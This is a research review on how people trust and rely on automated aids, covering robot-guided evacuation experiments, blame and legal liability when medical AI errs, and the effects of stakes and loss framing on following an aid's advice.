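One group of researchers has tested how people respond to a robot that fails before an evacuation, online and in a real building, with conflicting results. In the online simulations, many people refused to use a robot again after it had guided them badly. In the building, where smoke filled a hallway and set off an alarm, people followed a robot that had got lost minutes earlier.

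None of these experiments compared the same robot with and without an emergency, so we can't conclude from them that real danger makes people trust robots more. The closest comparison suggests that an emergency makes people choosier about which robots they use.

### Online evacuations

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments in which people recruited online had to escape from a maze-like virtual office. Participants played two rounds, each in a different maze, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Others wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or went to the wrong corner and stopped.

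In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus, which started to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time. Each round of that experiment ended after 60 seconds.

Ninety people in each experiment chose the robot in the first round. In the bonus experiment, 83 percent of those with an efficient robot chose it again, compared with 70 percent of those whose robot had failed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the emergency experiment, the figures were 97 and 52 percent. A robot's wandering had about the same effect as its stopping in the wrong place.

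In both experiments, at most about 40 percent of the people whose robot had failed still said they trusted it. Many bonus participants therefore used a robot they did not trust. Some wrote that it was better than no help, and others wrote that they were curious.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) used a more realistic scenario. A virtual robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then told them that a fire alarm had sounded and that they could take any path out. They had 30 seconds to leave. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants the robot had led directly to the meeting room, 71 percent followed it to the exit, compared with 24 percent of those it had led by the detour.

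### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, moved a similar scenario into a real building. They ran this study after the maze experiments, which were published later. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. A hidden researcher steered a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

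While the volunteers completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. With only 13 people in that group, the true rate could be as low as about 75 percent, but that is still far above the 24 percent in the virtual office.

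The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller variations. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot pointed six volunteers to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of the six squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

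Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. The 27 apparently include the two who stood still, so at most 25 went where the robot pointed.

| Experiment | Setting | Followed or used the robot after good guidance | Followed or used the robot after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
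| Maze with a cash bonus | Online | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Maze with a pretend emergency | Online | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Office with a fire alarm | Online | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Staged fire, main experiment | Real building | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Staged fire, variations | Real building | Not tested | 14 of 16, including two who stood still |

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, so people who followed it would have got out, although they had good reason to doubt it and knew another way out. The robot was clearly wrong only when it pointed to the dark room, and four of the six people who saw this failed to leave.

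*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports similar behavior in a later experiment with a larger group. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during sessions with 112 people who did not expect it. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent followed. People therefore readily follow a robot in front of them, although this result doesn't show how they respond to one they have seen fail.

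### Why the results might differ

The building experiment differed from the simulations in many ways at once, so comparing the two cannot test any single explanation. Participants' comments afterwards help to narrow the possibilities.

*The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people may overtrust a robot more when they feel they are in actual danger. Robinette and colleagues also warn that people pretending at home to be in an emergency are unlikely to feel the same rush of adrenaline as in a real one. But the volunteers' own accounts give this explanation little support. Some told Wagner and colleagues that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, mention low realism scores but also a noticeable change in confusion. Volunteers followed the robot whether or not they found the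 emergency realistic. People may play down their fear afterwards, so a measure such as heart rate would be better evidence.

The same accounts suggest that some volunteers expected the experimenters to keep them safe. Several explained away the risk as part of the experiment. They may have assumed that the robot's directions were part of it too, and followed them as they would a researcher's instructions. But believing they were safe can't be the whole explanation, because the online participants were at least as safe and many of them still abandoned the robot.

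Participants' reports best support the idea that people in the building did not consider whether to follow the robot. The online participants either had to decide whether to use it or read that they could take any path. Nobody presented this choice to the volunteers in the building, many of whom did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that they may not have realized they had a choice, in which case following the robot did not really show trust.

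However, 81 percent of the volunteers said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think the volunteers inferred this trust afterwards from what they had done. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the researchers accept what volunteers said about the sign and discount what they said about trust. Asking people which ways out they had considered, before asking about trust, would help test it.

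A robot's physical presence may also affect trust. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with real robots based their trust on direct observation and on sharing a space with the robots. One said they trusted the robots most of the time because "they're in the room, physically". People who worked with virtual robots based their trust on how reliable the robots' alerts were. If that is generally true, a failure should reduce trust in a virtual robot more than in a real one.

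*Virtual reality check* (2023) compared guidance from a real robot with the same kind of guidance in virtual reality and on a screen. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference. At first, people followed the real robot about 1.2 meters more closely than the one on the screen. The online participants probably didn't just misread the robot's signals, because *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2016) found that people mostly understood virtual, remote and physical robots about equally well.

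The kind of error explains less. In the mazes, a robot's failure could lose participants their bonus or end their simulated life, while in the building it only delayed them a little. But the detour in the virtual office was just as harmless, and only 24 percent of people followed the robot after it. Most volunteers in the building said they had recognized the robot's mistake, but they may have thought it irrelevant, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still know where the emergency exits are. Pointing to a dark room was harder to excuse, and all six people who saw the robot do it said afterwards that they would not trust it again.

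The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under the emergency's time pressure. The virtual robots in the pretend emergencies also carried emergency signs, so the signs alone can't explain the difference, but a brightly lit machine in real smoke may look more official. People also defer to robots that have no obvious authority. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot outside a locked dormitory asked people to let it in. Fifteen people thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

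### Apologies and promises

In the virtual office, Robinette and colleagues also tested whether people would follow a robot again after it apologized or promised to do better. The experiment had 319 participants in eight groups, and the robot took the detour in all but one. For some groups, a speech bubble appeared above the robot as soon as it reached the meeting room, with either an apology for taking so long or a promise to be a better guide next time. Other groups saw a similar message during the emergency, when the robot was pointing to an exit.

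The early messages did not clearly raise the share of people who followed the robot. The late apology and late promise raised it to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake. A late message reading "This exit is closer" did the same, although the two nearby exits were about equally far away. An empty speech bubble had no clear effect, so the messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot.

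Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" concerns a decision people are making now. The late promise worked clearly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the early and late apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The researchers excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply only to people who had taken it in.

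None of these messages gave people evidence that the robot had improved, yet a single sentence at the right moment could undo much of the effect of a visible error, even when the sentence was misleading. The skepticism people showed online was therefore easily reversed, which makes the conflict between the virtual office and the building a little less surprising.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, placed people in a simulated emergency with a guide robot and a crowd of animated characters. When the robot's directions differed from the crowd's movement, people were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation.

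### Virtual fires and shootings

Virtual reality lets researchers simulate threats that would be too dangerous or distressing to stage in a real building. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations of a fire and a shooting. Participants meet a physical robot in the laboratory, then put on a headset and see virtual copies of the room and the robot. They then tour virtual university buildings with the robot, using special footwear to walk.

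*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that addresses the possibility that people follow a robot because they don't realize they have a choice. The robot encourages participants to explore the first building freely, then asks them to lead the way out through any exit they like. In the second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants then hear gunshots and see an animated character die.

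For one group, the robot announces that it will power down. For the others, a humanlike or a more mechanical robot recommends hiding and later tries to lead them toward a distant exit near the shooter. Other characters have already escaped through closer exits in full view. Holbrook and colleagues write that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in earlier experiments with real robots. They list the work of Nayyar and colleagues among those real-world experiments, although its emergency was simulated.

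In *How I AI*, an undated interview published by UC Merced, Holbrook says that robots led people past clearly marked exits, and that people followed humanlike robots significantly more often than mechanical ones. In one study, more than half of the participants delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay. If people do this after practicing with the exits, they can't be following robots only because they don't realize they have a choice. But hiding can be sensible during a shooting, and some people would stay put without any advice, so the figure means little without a comparison to people whose robot had powered down.

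Two recent simulations of school shootings are less directly relevant. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) examines robots as obstacles rather than guides. Participants played the shooter, and a robot that approached them aggressively with lights and smoke cut the number of victims by 46.6 percent.

*Run, Hide, or Freeze* (Kapadia, Franczak and colleagues, 2025) varied how disturbing an emergency was, though it involved no robot. The study put 285 people in a simulated school shooting where animated students ran, hid or did a mixture of both. The odds that participants spent most of their time running were about twice as high when the students ran as when they hid. Adding blood, screams and the noise of a panicked crowd made no significant difference. A more frightening scene may therefore affect people's decisions less than the behaviour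 of others does, although this was a computer simulation and the shooter never targeted the participants.

### Whether the emergency made people follow

The two maze experiments come closest to comparing people's choices with and without an emergency. In the bonus version, 85 percent of people chose the robot before they knew how good it was, compared with 70 percent in the emergency version. Many people in the emergency version said they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they survived.

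After the first round, people were 13 percentage points more likely to use an efficient robot than a failed one in the bonus version, and 45 points more likely in the emergency version. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two figures less than 1 percent of the time. People in the pretend emergency seem to have responded more strongly to the robot's record, which fits the idea that threat makes an aid's errors matter more.

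This comparison has serious weaknesses. The emergency robot had arms and signs that the bonus robot lacked, and the instructions and time limits also differed. The researchers ran the versions as separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people between them. The bonus participants also had something to lose, so the experiments mainly compared two kinds of stakes rather than danger with safety. Wagner describes choices without an emergency as "coin toss decision-making" in a set of slides, but the phrase is hard to interpret without the numbers behind it.

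The staged fire had no comparison group that left the building without smoke or an alarm. Holbrook and Wagner's virtual shooting experiment compared people who got a robot's advice with people who didn't, but all of them faced the shooter. These experiments can show that people keep following a robot under threat, but not that the threat made them more likely to follow it.

People also obey faulty robots when there is no danger. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a robot's odd request even though it had made errors. So the volunteers in the smoke might have followed their robot just as readily if it had pointed to the back exit at the end of an ordinary session.

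Researchers could test this by having the same robot get lost on the way to the same room, then sounding the alarm for only half the participants. For the other half, the session would end without an alarm, and the robot would point to the same exit. If everyone followed the robot during the alarm but only half of the other group did, the emergency would have increased reliance. If nearly everyone in both groups followed it, the experiment could not detect an increase, because reliance would already be close to its maximum without the alarm. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with the robot pointing somewhere people are less willing to go, such as the dark room.

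## Who is blamed when the aid is wrong

Suppose a doctor in a crowded emergency department uses an AI program that checks head scans for bleeding. It marks a patient's scan as normal, so she sends him home. The next day he returns with a bleed that was visible on the scan. Whether she keeps using the program may depend on what she thinks caused the mistake and whom she expects the hospital or a court to blame if it happens again.

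Blame could therefore influence whether stress raises or lowers reliance. But none of the experiments below varied both stress and blame, so the only support for this idea comes from combining separate findings.

### Explaining a past mistake

The cause of a mistake matters because it affects what the doctor should expect from the program next time.

| What she blames | Example | Predicted effect on her reliance |
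|---|---|---|
| The program | It often misses small bleeds | Falls |
| Herself | She overlooked the patient's symptoms | Stays the same or rises |
| The conditions | The patient moved and blurred the scan | Stays the same for clear scans |
| An adversary | A hacker altered the program | Falls until someone repairs it |

Blaming herself could raise her reliance because it lowers her self-confidence and leaves her trust in the program alone.

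If she blames the conditions for a mistake, she should keep relying on the program as much as before only if the conditions improve. Suppose the program misses 5 percent of bleeds on clear scans and 40 percent on blurred ones. If blurred scans are rare, she can excuse the mistake and rely on the program as before. If the department is so rushed that half the scans are blurred, the program will miss 22.5 percent of bleeds, and she should check its results more often even though she doesn't think the program is at fault.

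Stress might change which cause she blames. The crowding gives her an obvious excuse for the program, which would protect her trust in it. But it might also make her own part in the mistake more painful to admit, and lead her to blame the program to protect her self-esteem. These reactions would have opposite effects on her reliance.

### Telling people why an aid failed

The most direct way to test the doctor's first question is to give people different explanations for an aid's failures. Bisantz and Seong did this in an experiment on military decision aids, described in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) and in a journal article the following year. They compared failures that people attributed to sabotage, failures attributed to faulty hardware or software, and failures with no stated cause. This design can separate the effect of the failures'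 cause from the effect of their number if the aid fails equally often in every group.

Bisantz and Seong concluded that the stated cause of an error may affect both trust and use, but they claimed only "some support" for their theory of what shapes trust. Their experiment is a reason to take the cause of an error seriously, but it isn't enough to establish whether people forgive sabotage more or less readily than a software fault.

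Daly's simulation of air command doesn't show whether an enemy attack lowers trust in the aid more than an equally serious software bug would. The participants who read about an attack also read that it had made the aid less reliable, which could by itself explain their low trust. In the earlier simulation that Daly describes, suspecting an enemy attack had no effect on how trustingly people behaved.

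Explaining why an aid makes errors can also preserve unwarranted trust in it, as it did in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. A doctor who learns that the program misreads blurred scans might likewise excuse mistakes that blurring didn't cause.

### Incompetence, selfishness and broken promises

People might react more strongly to an aid that seems to work against them than to one that just performs poorly. For example, the doctor might forgive a program that misses small bleeds, but not one that its maker designed to save money by discouraging further tests.

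Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, tested a version of this idea with 44 people. Each participant lent $1 to $13 a round to a "runner", either a person or a small humanlike robot, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and could share the earnings. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the runner let the participant down in one of three ways. Some runners performed badly, bumping into buildings and searching where there were no boxes. Others collected mostly red boxes, which paid only the runner. The rest did well but returned less money than they had promised. The runner returned the same amount in all three cases, so only the reason for the disappointing return differed.

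Bad performance lowered participants' ratings of the runner's ability more than the other failures did. But the reason for the failure had no clear effect on how much they lent, the closest measure here to reliance. It also had no clear effect on how fair or well-meaning they considered the runner.

After the failures, participants lent more to the robot than to the human. But the robot sat near the participant, moving and talking, while the human was in another room, so the difference may not mean that people blame a machine less for letting them down. Alarcon and colleagues add that a robot keeping money for itself may have confused participants, since it has no use for money.

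The researchers describe their sample as too small. With about 15 people for each kind of failure, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the experiment leaves open whether a selfish aid loses users faster than an incompetent one.

### When the same error has different results

Suppose a program misses a bleed. One doctor spots the bleed herself and overrides the program, while another defers to it and the patient suffers. Both doctors have seen the program make the same mistake, so if people judged aids purely by their accuracy, both would lose the same amount of trust in it.

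*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment at the University of Michigan with 75 people. They studied 150 pictures for two seconds each, then wrote about famous people for four minutes so that their memory of the pictures would fade. In each of 40 trials, they picked which of two pictures they had seen, received an automated aid's answer, and chose again. After learning whether their final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

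| First answer | Aid's answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When participants' first answer was right and the aid was wrong, their trust fell 5.0 points if they followed the aid and 3.7 if they ignored it (p = 0.01). The researchers call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The researchers also expected people to blame the aid more for leading them away from a right answer than for confirming a wrong one. Trust fell 5.0 points in the first case and 4.2 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

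Outcome bias may not be the whole explanation, because participants chose whether to follow the aid. The researchers compared each person's own reactions, which controls for differences between people but not for changes in one person's trust over time. Someone may follow the aid just when their trust is highest, which leaves it more room to drop.

When people rejected the aid's correct advice and ended up wrong, their trust in it still rose by 1.6 points, about what one would expect if they blamed themselves rather than the aid. But they had only two pictures to choose from, so once they learned that their own answer was wrong, they knew the aid had been right. In an emergency department, days may pass before anyone knows whether the aid was right, and the answer may never be as clear.

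Trust rose only slightly more when correct advice led to a right final answer than when people ignored it, by 1.9 points compared with 1.6 (p = 0.29). Yang, Schemanske and Searle suggest that this may reflect a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for successes and blame failures on outside causes. If so, the participants gave the aid too little credit for its help. The experiment did not measure whom they credited or blamed, so this is only one possible explanation for a small difference.

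These participants were not under any special stress, but the results suggest how time pressure might raise reliance at first and lower trust later. Suppose a program contradicts a doctor's correct judgment ten times, and she overrides it six times when she has enough time but only twice when hurried. Based on the experiment's averages, she would lose about 42 points of trust with enough time and 47 when hurried, ignoring any trust she regained in between. The 5-point difference is small compared with the loss from the errors themselves, but it could be larger when a mistake injures a patient rather than lowers a score in a memory test.

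### Expecting to take the blame

If the doctor and the program disagree about the next patient, she could make a mistake by following the program when it is wrong or overriding it when it is right. Following it might give her an excuse, since the hospital provided the software, but it might also look like negligence, since she ignored her own examination. The prospect of blame should push her toward whichever choice she thinks she could defend more easily.

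Some of that blame may come from juries. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 in which more than 1,300 US adults judged two invented lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. One group heard nothing about AI, and four other groups heard different accounts of an AI that had also read the images.

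According to AZmed, which sells AI for reading medical images, 72.9 percent of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Penn State reports that participants were less likely to do so when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Bernstein warns that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Participants blamed the radiologist less if they knew the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A doctor has a better reason for dismissing an AI's alarm if the AI raises many false ones. Publishing error rates could therefore make doctors more willing to override an aid, even if the figures don't change their own opinion of it.

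In both lawsuits, the radiologist had missed a real problem. Doctors who expected jurors to behave this way would have a strong reason to act on an AI's warnings, but little reason to rely on it when it marks a scan as normal. The cases don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment.

How a doctor uses the AI can matter as much as the final decision. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Jurors were less likely to find fault when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when the radiologist had read it only after the AI flagged it. Perhaps the first reading showed that the radiologist had thought about the scan independently. According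 to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. Reading twice also takes time, so doctors in a crowded department may be unable to do it when they are most likely to need the defense.

People who follow bad advice may also be able to shift slightly less blame to an AI than to a human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports how people divided responsibility between an adviser and someone who had made a selfish or generous choice. When the person had followed selfish advice, the adviser's responsibility score averaged 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. For generous advice, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0. When the person had defied the advice, the type of adviser made no clear difference. The gaps are at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and choosing selfishly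 is different from making an honest mistake.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) similarly suggests that responsibility stays with the human when an AI corrects a human adviser. The researchers inferred this from trust ratings, not from questions about responsibility, and the AI's corrections were always right.

All these experiments on responsibility tested how observers judge someone else. The jurors were members of the public, not radiologists, and nobody measured whether doctors who expect such judgments use AI differently. A doctor might misjudge what a jury would think, or worry more about her supervisor than a lawsuit.

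### How stress and blame might combine

Stress could make the doctor care more about blame. The effect on her reliance would then depend on where she works. Suppose she counts the harm to a patient as 1 unit, whichever way she errs. If she ignores blame, she should follow the program whenever it is less than 50 percent likely to be wrong. Now suppose that she fears blame, and that her hospital mostly punishes doctors for overriding the program. Overriding it when it is right costs her 3 more units, and following it when it is wrong costs her 1 more. She should then follow it if:

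chance it is wrong × (1 + 1) < chance it is right × (1 + 3)

This holds as long as the program is less than 67 percent likely to be wrong. In a hospital that mostly punishes doctors for following the program's mistakes, the two penalties swap and the limit drops to 33 percent.

If a clinician thinks a program is 60 percent likely to be wrong about a patient, she will normally override it, but fear of blame will make her follow it in a hospital that punishes overriding. If she thinks it is 40 percent likely to be wrong, she will normally follow it, but fear of blame will make her override it in a hospital that punishes following. The same fear could therefore raise reliance on the program in one hospital and lower it in another.

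This prediction assumes that stress makes people care more about blame, which these experiments did not test. McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a panel judges participants, but the panel did not judge how they used the AI afterwards, so participants had no reason to think that following or ignoring it would earn them more criticism.

Some people in other experiments may have been passing responsibility to someone else. These include stressed participants who deferred to an AI when choosing supplies for a group, and evacuees who followed a robot because they thought the danger was part of the experiment. However, neither group mentioned fear of blame when explaining their choices. The participants choosing supplies said they were unsure what others needed, and the evacuees said they were confident they were safe.

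## High stakes and the framing of losses

People who rely on an automated aid risk more than blame. They can also lose money or property, or someone can get hurt. Higher stakes could make people warier of an aid that might fail, or more willing to rely on it if it seems to be their best chance of avoiding the loss.

In experiments so far, people with more to lose have taken longer to decide or done more of the work themselves, but they have not been consistently more or less likely to follow an aid's advice. There is hardly any evidence on whether people treat an aid differently when the same stakes are framed as possible losses rather than possible gains.

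### Reference points and loss aversion

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually what they have or expect to have. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the strength of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students:

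value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so losing $100 feels less than twice as bad as losing $50.

Suppose the cooling system fails on a ship carrying $100,000 worth of fruit. The engineer can repair it by hand, which is slow but certain to save half the fruit. Or she can run an automated repair program, which has an even chance of saving all the fruit or none. She might think of the whole cargo as something she still has or as already lost. The table shows the formula's value for each option in each case, in thousands of dollars. In the last row, the cooling system works and she can let the program adjust it to save fuel.

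| How the engineer sees it | Acting by hand | Using the program | Value of acting by hand | Value of using the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She still has the whole cargo | Certain loss of $50,000 | Even chance of losing $100,000 or nothing | −70.4 | −64.7 |
| The cargo is already lost | Certain gain of $50,000 | Even chance of gaining $100,000 or nothing | 31.3 | 28.8 |
| The cargo is safe | No change | Even chance of gaining $6,000 or losing $4,000 | 0 | −1.4 |

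The fruit and the odds are the same in the first two rows, but she prefers the doubtful program only when acting by hand looks like a certain loss rather than a certain gain. In the last row she turns down a program that would save $1,000 on average, because its possible failure matters more to her than its possible success. Prospect theory also describes how people distort probabilities, but that doesn't change the preferred option in these examples.

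Research outside automation provides good evidence for this kind of reversal. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe program was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it.

Danger could therefore make people more or less willing to rely on automation. Someone who thinks they are trapped in a burning building might follow a robot they doubt, while someone who can see a clear way out might not take that risk.

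Multiplying every amount in the table by 20 would multiply every value by about 14, so the engineer would still prefer the same options. If the formula is right, raising the stakes makes a choice more important but doesn't change which option people prefer, as long as their reference point for gains and losses stays the same.

### Fifty dollars to lose

In a George Mason University experiment published by Satterfield and colleagues in 2017, people with more to lose took over more of an automated teammate's work. Each of the 30 participants received $50 before a seven-minute air defense simulation. Those who scored below a set number of points lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Shaw gives the full rules.

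Participants used four drones to protect one zone, and the teammate used four to protect another. Red and orange enemies flew through both zones toward a no-fly area. Participants could also destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, but they earned less than if the teammate destroyed them.

| What happens in the teammate's zone | Points for a red enemy | Points for an orange enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate destroys the enemy | +50 | +25 |
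| The participant destroys the enemy | +30 | +15 |
| The enemy reaches the no-fly area | −30 | −15 |

The group with $40 at risk intervened more in the teammate's zone and let fewer enemies through, but did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that when the stakes are high, people may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

Whether the work was unnecessary depends on how good the teammate was. If p is its chance of destroying a red enemy, leaving the enemy to it earns an average of:

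50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30

Intervening earns 30 points, so it is the better choice only if the teammate's chance of success, p, is below 75 percent (80p − 30 < 30). The threshold is the same for orange enemies because all their points are half as large. Shaw does not report the teammate's success rate, so we can't tell whether participants should have intervened more or less than they did.

This calculation assumes that intervening always succeeds and loses no points elsewhere. If participants hit only 90 percent of the red enemies they went after, they would earn an average of 24 points by intervening, and the limit would drop to 67.5 percent. Sending a drone away could also leave their own zone exposed. If this made them 10 percentage points less likely to destroy a red enemy there, they would lose another 8 points on average, and the limit would drop further, to 57.5 percent.

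The scoring may also explain how the $40 group let fewer enemies through without earning more points. Stopping a red enemy that the teammate would have missed gains 60 points, but destroying one that it would have hit loses 20, so three needless interventions cancel out one useful one. Each group also had only about 15 people, which could have been too few to detect a real difference in scores.

Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust, but loss aversion could produce it too. Someone who judged each red enemy separately, using the value formula, would intervene unless the teammate's chance of success was above about 85 percent. They would take over even when they correctly believed the teammate had an 80 percent chance of success, and would lose an average of 4 points by doing so.

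Loss aversion about the money is a less convincing explanation. Participants kept their $50 if their total score was high enough, so the best strategy was whatever made that most likely, whether $10 or $40 was at risk. For example, suppose a participant needs 30 more points and the only red enemy left is in the teammate's zone. He should destroy it himself if he is sure he can, even if the teammate would succeed 90 percent of the time. If he needs 50 points, he should leave it to the teammate, because intervening can't earn him enough.

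The larger sum did give people a reason to try harder. Watching two zones is more work than watching one, and participants with $40 at risk may have been more willing to do it. Comparing performance in the two zones would help distinguish effort from distrust. People who were trying harder should have let fewer enemies through their own zone too, while people who merely distrusted the teammate might have neglected their own zone to watch the teammate's.

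Both groups faced a possible loss, so the experiment varied the size of the stakes, not their framing. But the researchers chose $40 because Harinck and colleagues had found loss aversion only for sums of about that size or more. If that finding is right, the $10 group may not have been loss averse, and the formula's prediction that size alone doesn't matter would fail for small sums.

### Advice without a safe option

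Participants in the drone simulation could choose a fairly safe 30 points over a gamble, but people who receive advice often have no such option. If a doctor and a program disagree about whether a bone is broken, and a mistake would be equally bad either way, the doctor should choose the answer that is more likely to be right, however much she dislikes losses. Higher stakes might make her think harder about which answer that is, but they aren't a reason to prefer her own answer or the program's.

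In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people, recruited online, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone get this right only about 55 percent of the time. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, and answered again. The AI misjudged half the reviews. Depending on their group, participants saw the verdict alone, with influential words highlighted, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

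Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under one, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under another, they also lost 80 cents for each mistake. Under the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The possible loss made people spend 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Haduong and Smith had predicted that people with something to lose would get better at telling good advice from bad. To test this, they measured how often people corrected a mistake after good advice and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. Someone who simply followed the AI more would correct more mistakes but also give up more right answers.

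The effect of a possible loss depended on what participants saw. With ChatGPT's explanations, it reduced the rate of corrected mistakes by about 5 percent and the rate of right answers kept by about 8 percent, so people used the advice less well rather than just relying on it more or less. With highlighted words, they corrected more mistakes and kept about as many right answers. With only the verdict, they corrected about as many mistakes but kept fewer right answers.

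Some of this variation may be chance. Under each payment rule, each person judged only four reviews that the AI had got right, and had probably misjudged about two of those at first. The measure of corrected mistakes is therefore based on very few answers from each person.

The time limit was more clearly harmful, especially with ChatGPT's explanations, where both rates fell significantly. One participant said they "just went with it" when following the AI in the timed round. Haduong and Smith think people in a hurry generally relied more on the AI. But greater reliance alone should have led them to correct more of their mistakes, and they corrected fewer.

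The first version of the paper, titled *Raising the Stakes*, reported that when the stakes were higher, people used AI advice more appropriately and rejected bad advice more often. The latest version does not support either claim as a general rule.

Adding the 80-cent deduction also raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30 and made part of that difference a loss. Either change could have led people to take the extra time.

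*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, changed only the size of the stakes. In two experiments, with 44 and 55 participants, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer, and then gave a final answer. An accurate final answer earned €20 and an inaccurate one cost €10 when the stakes were high, compared with €1 and €0.50 when they were low, so the gain was always twice the loss.

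The stakes made almost no difference to how far people moved toward the adviser's answer. The average weight of advice was 0.412 for low stakes and 0.416 for high stakes in the first experiment, and 0.381 and 0.391 in the second. A rough calculation from the published test results suggests that high stakes raised the weight of advice by at most about 0.035 in either experiment, if everyone responded to the stakes in the same way.

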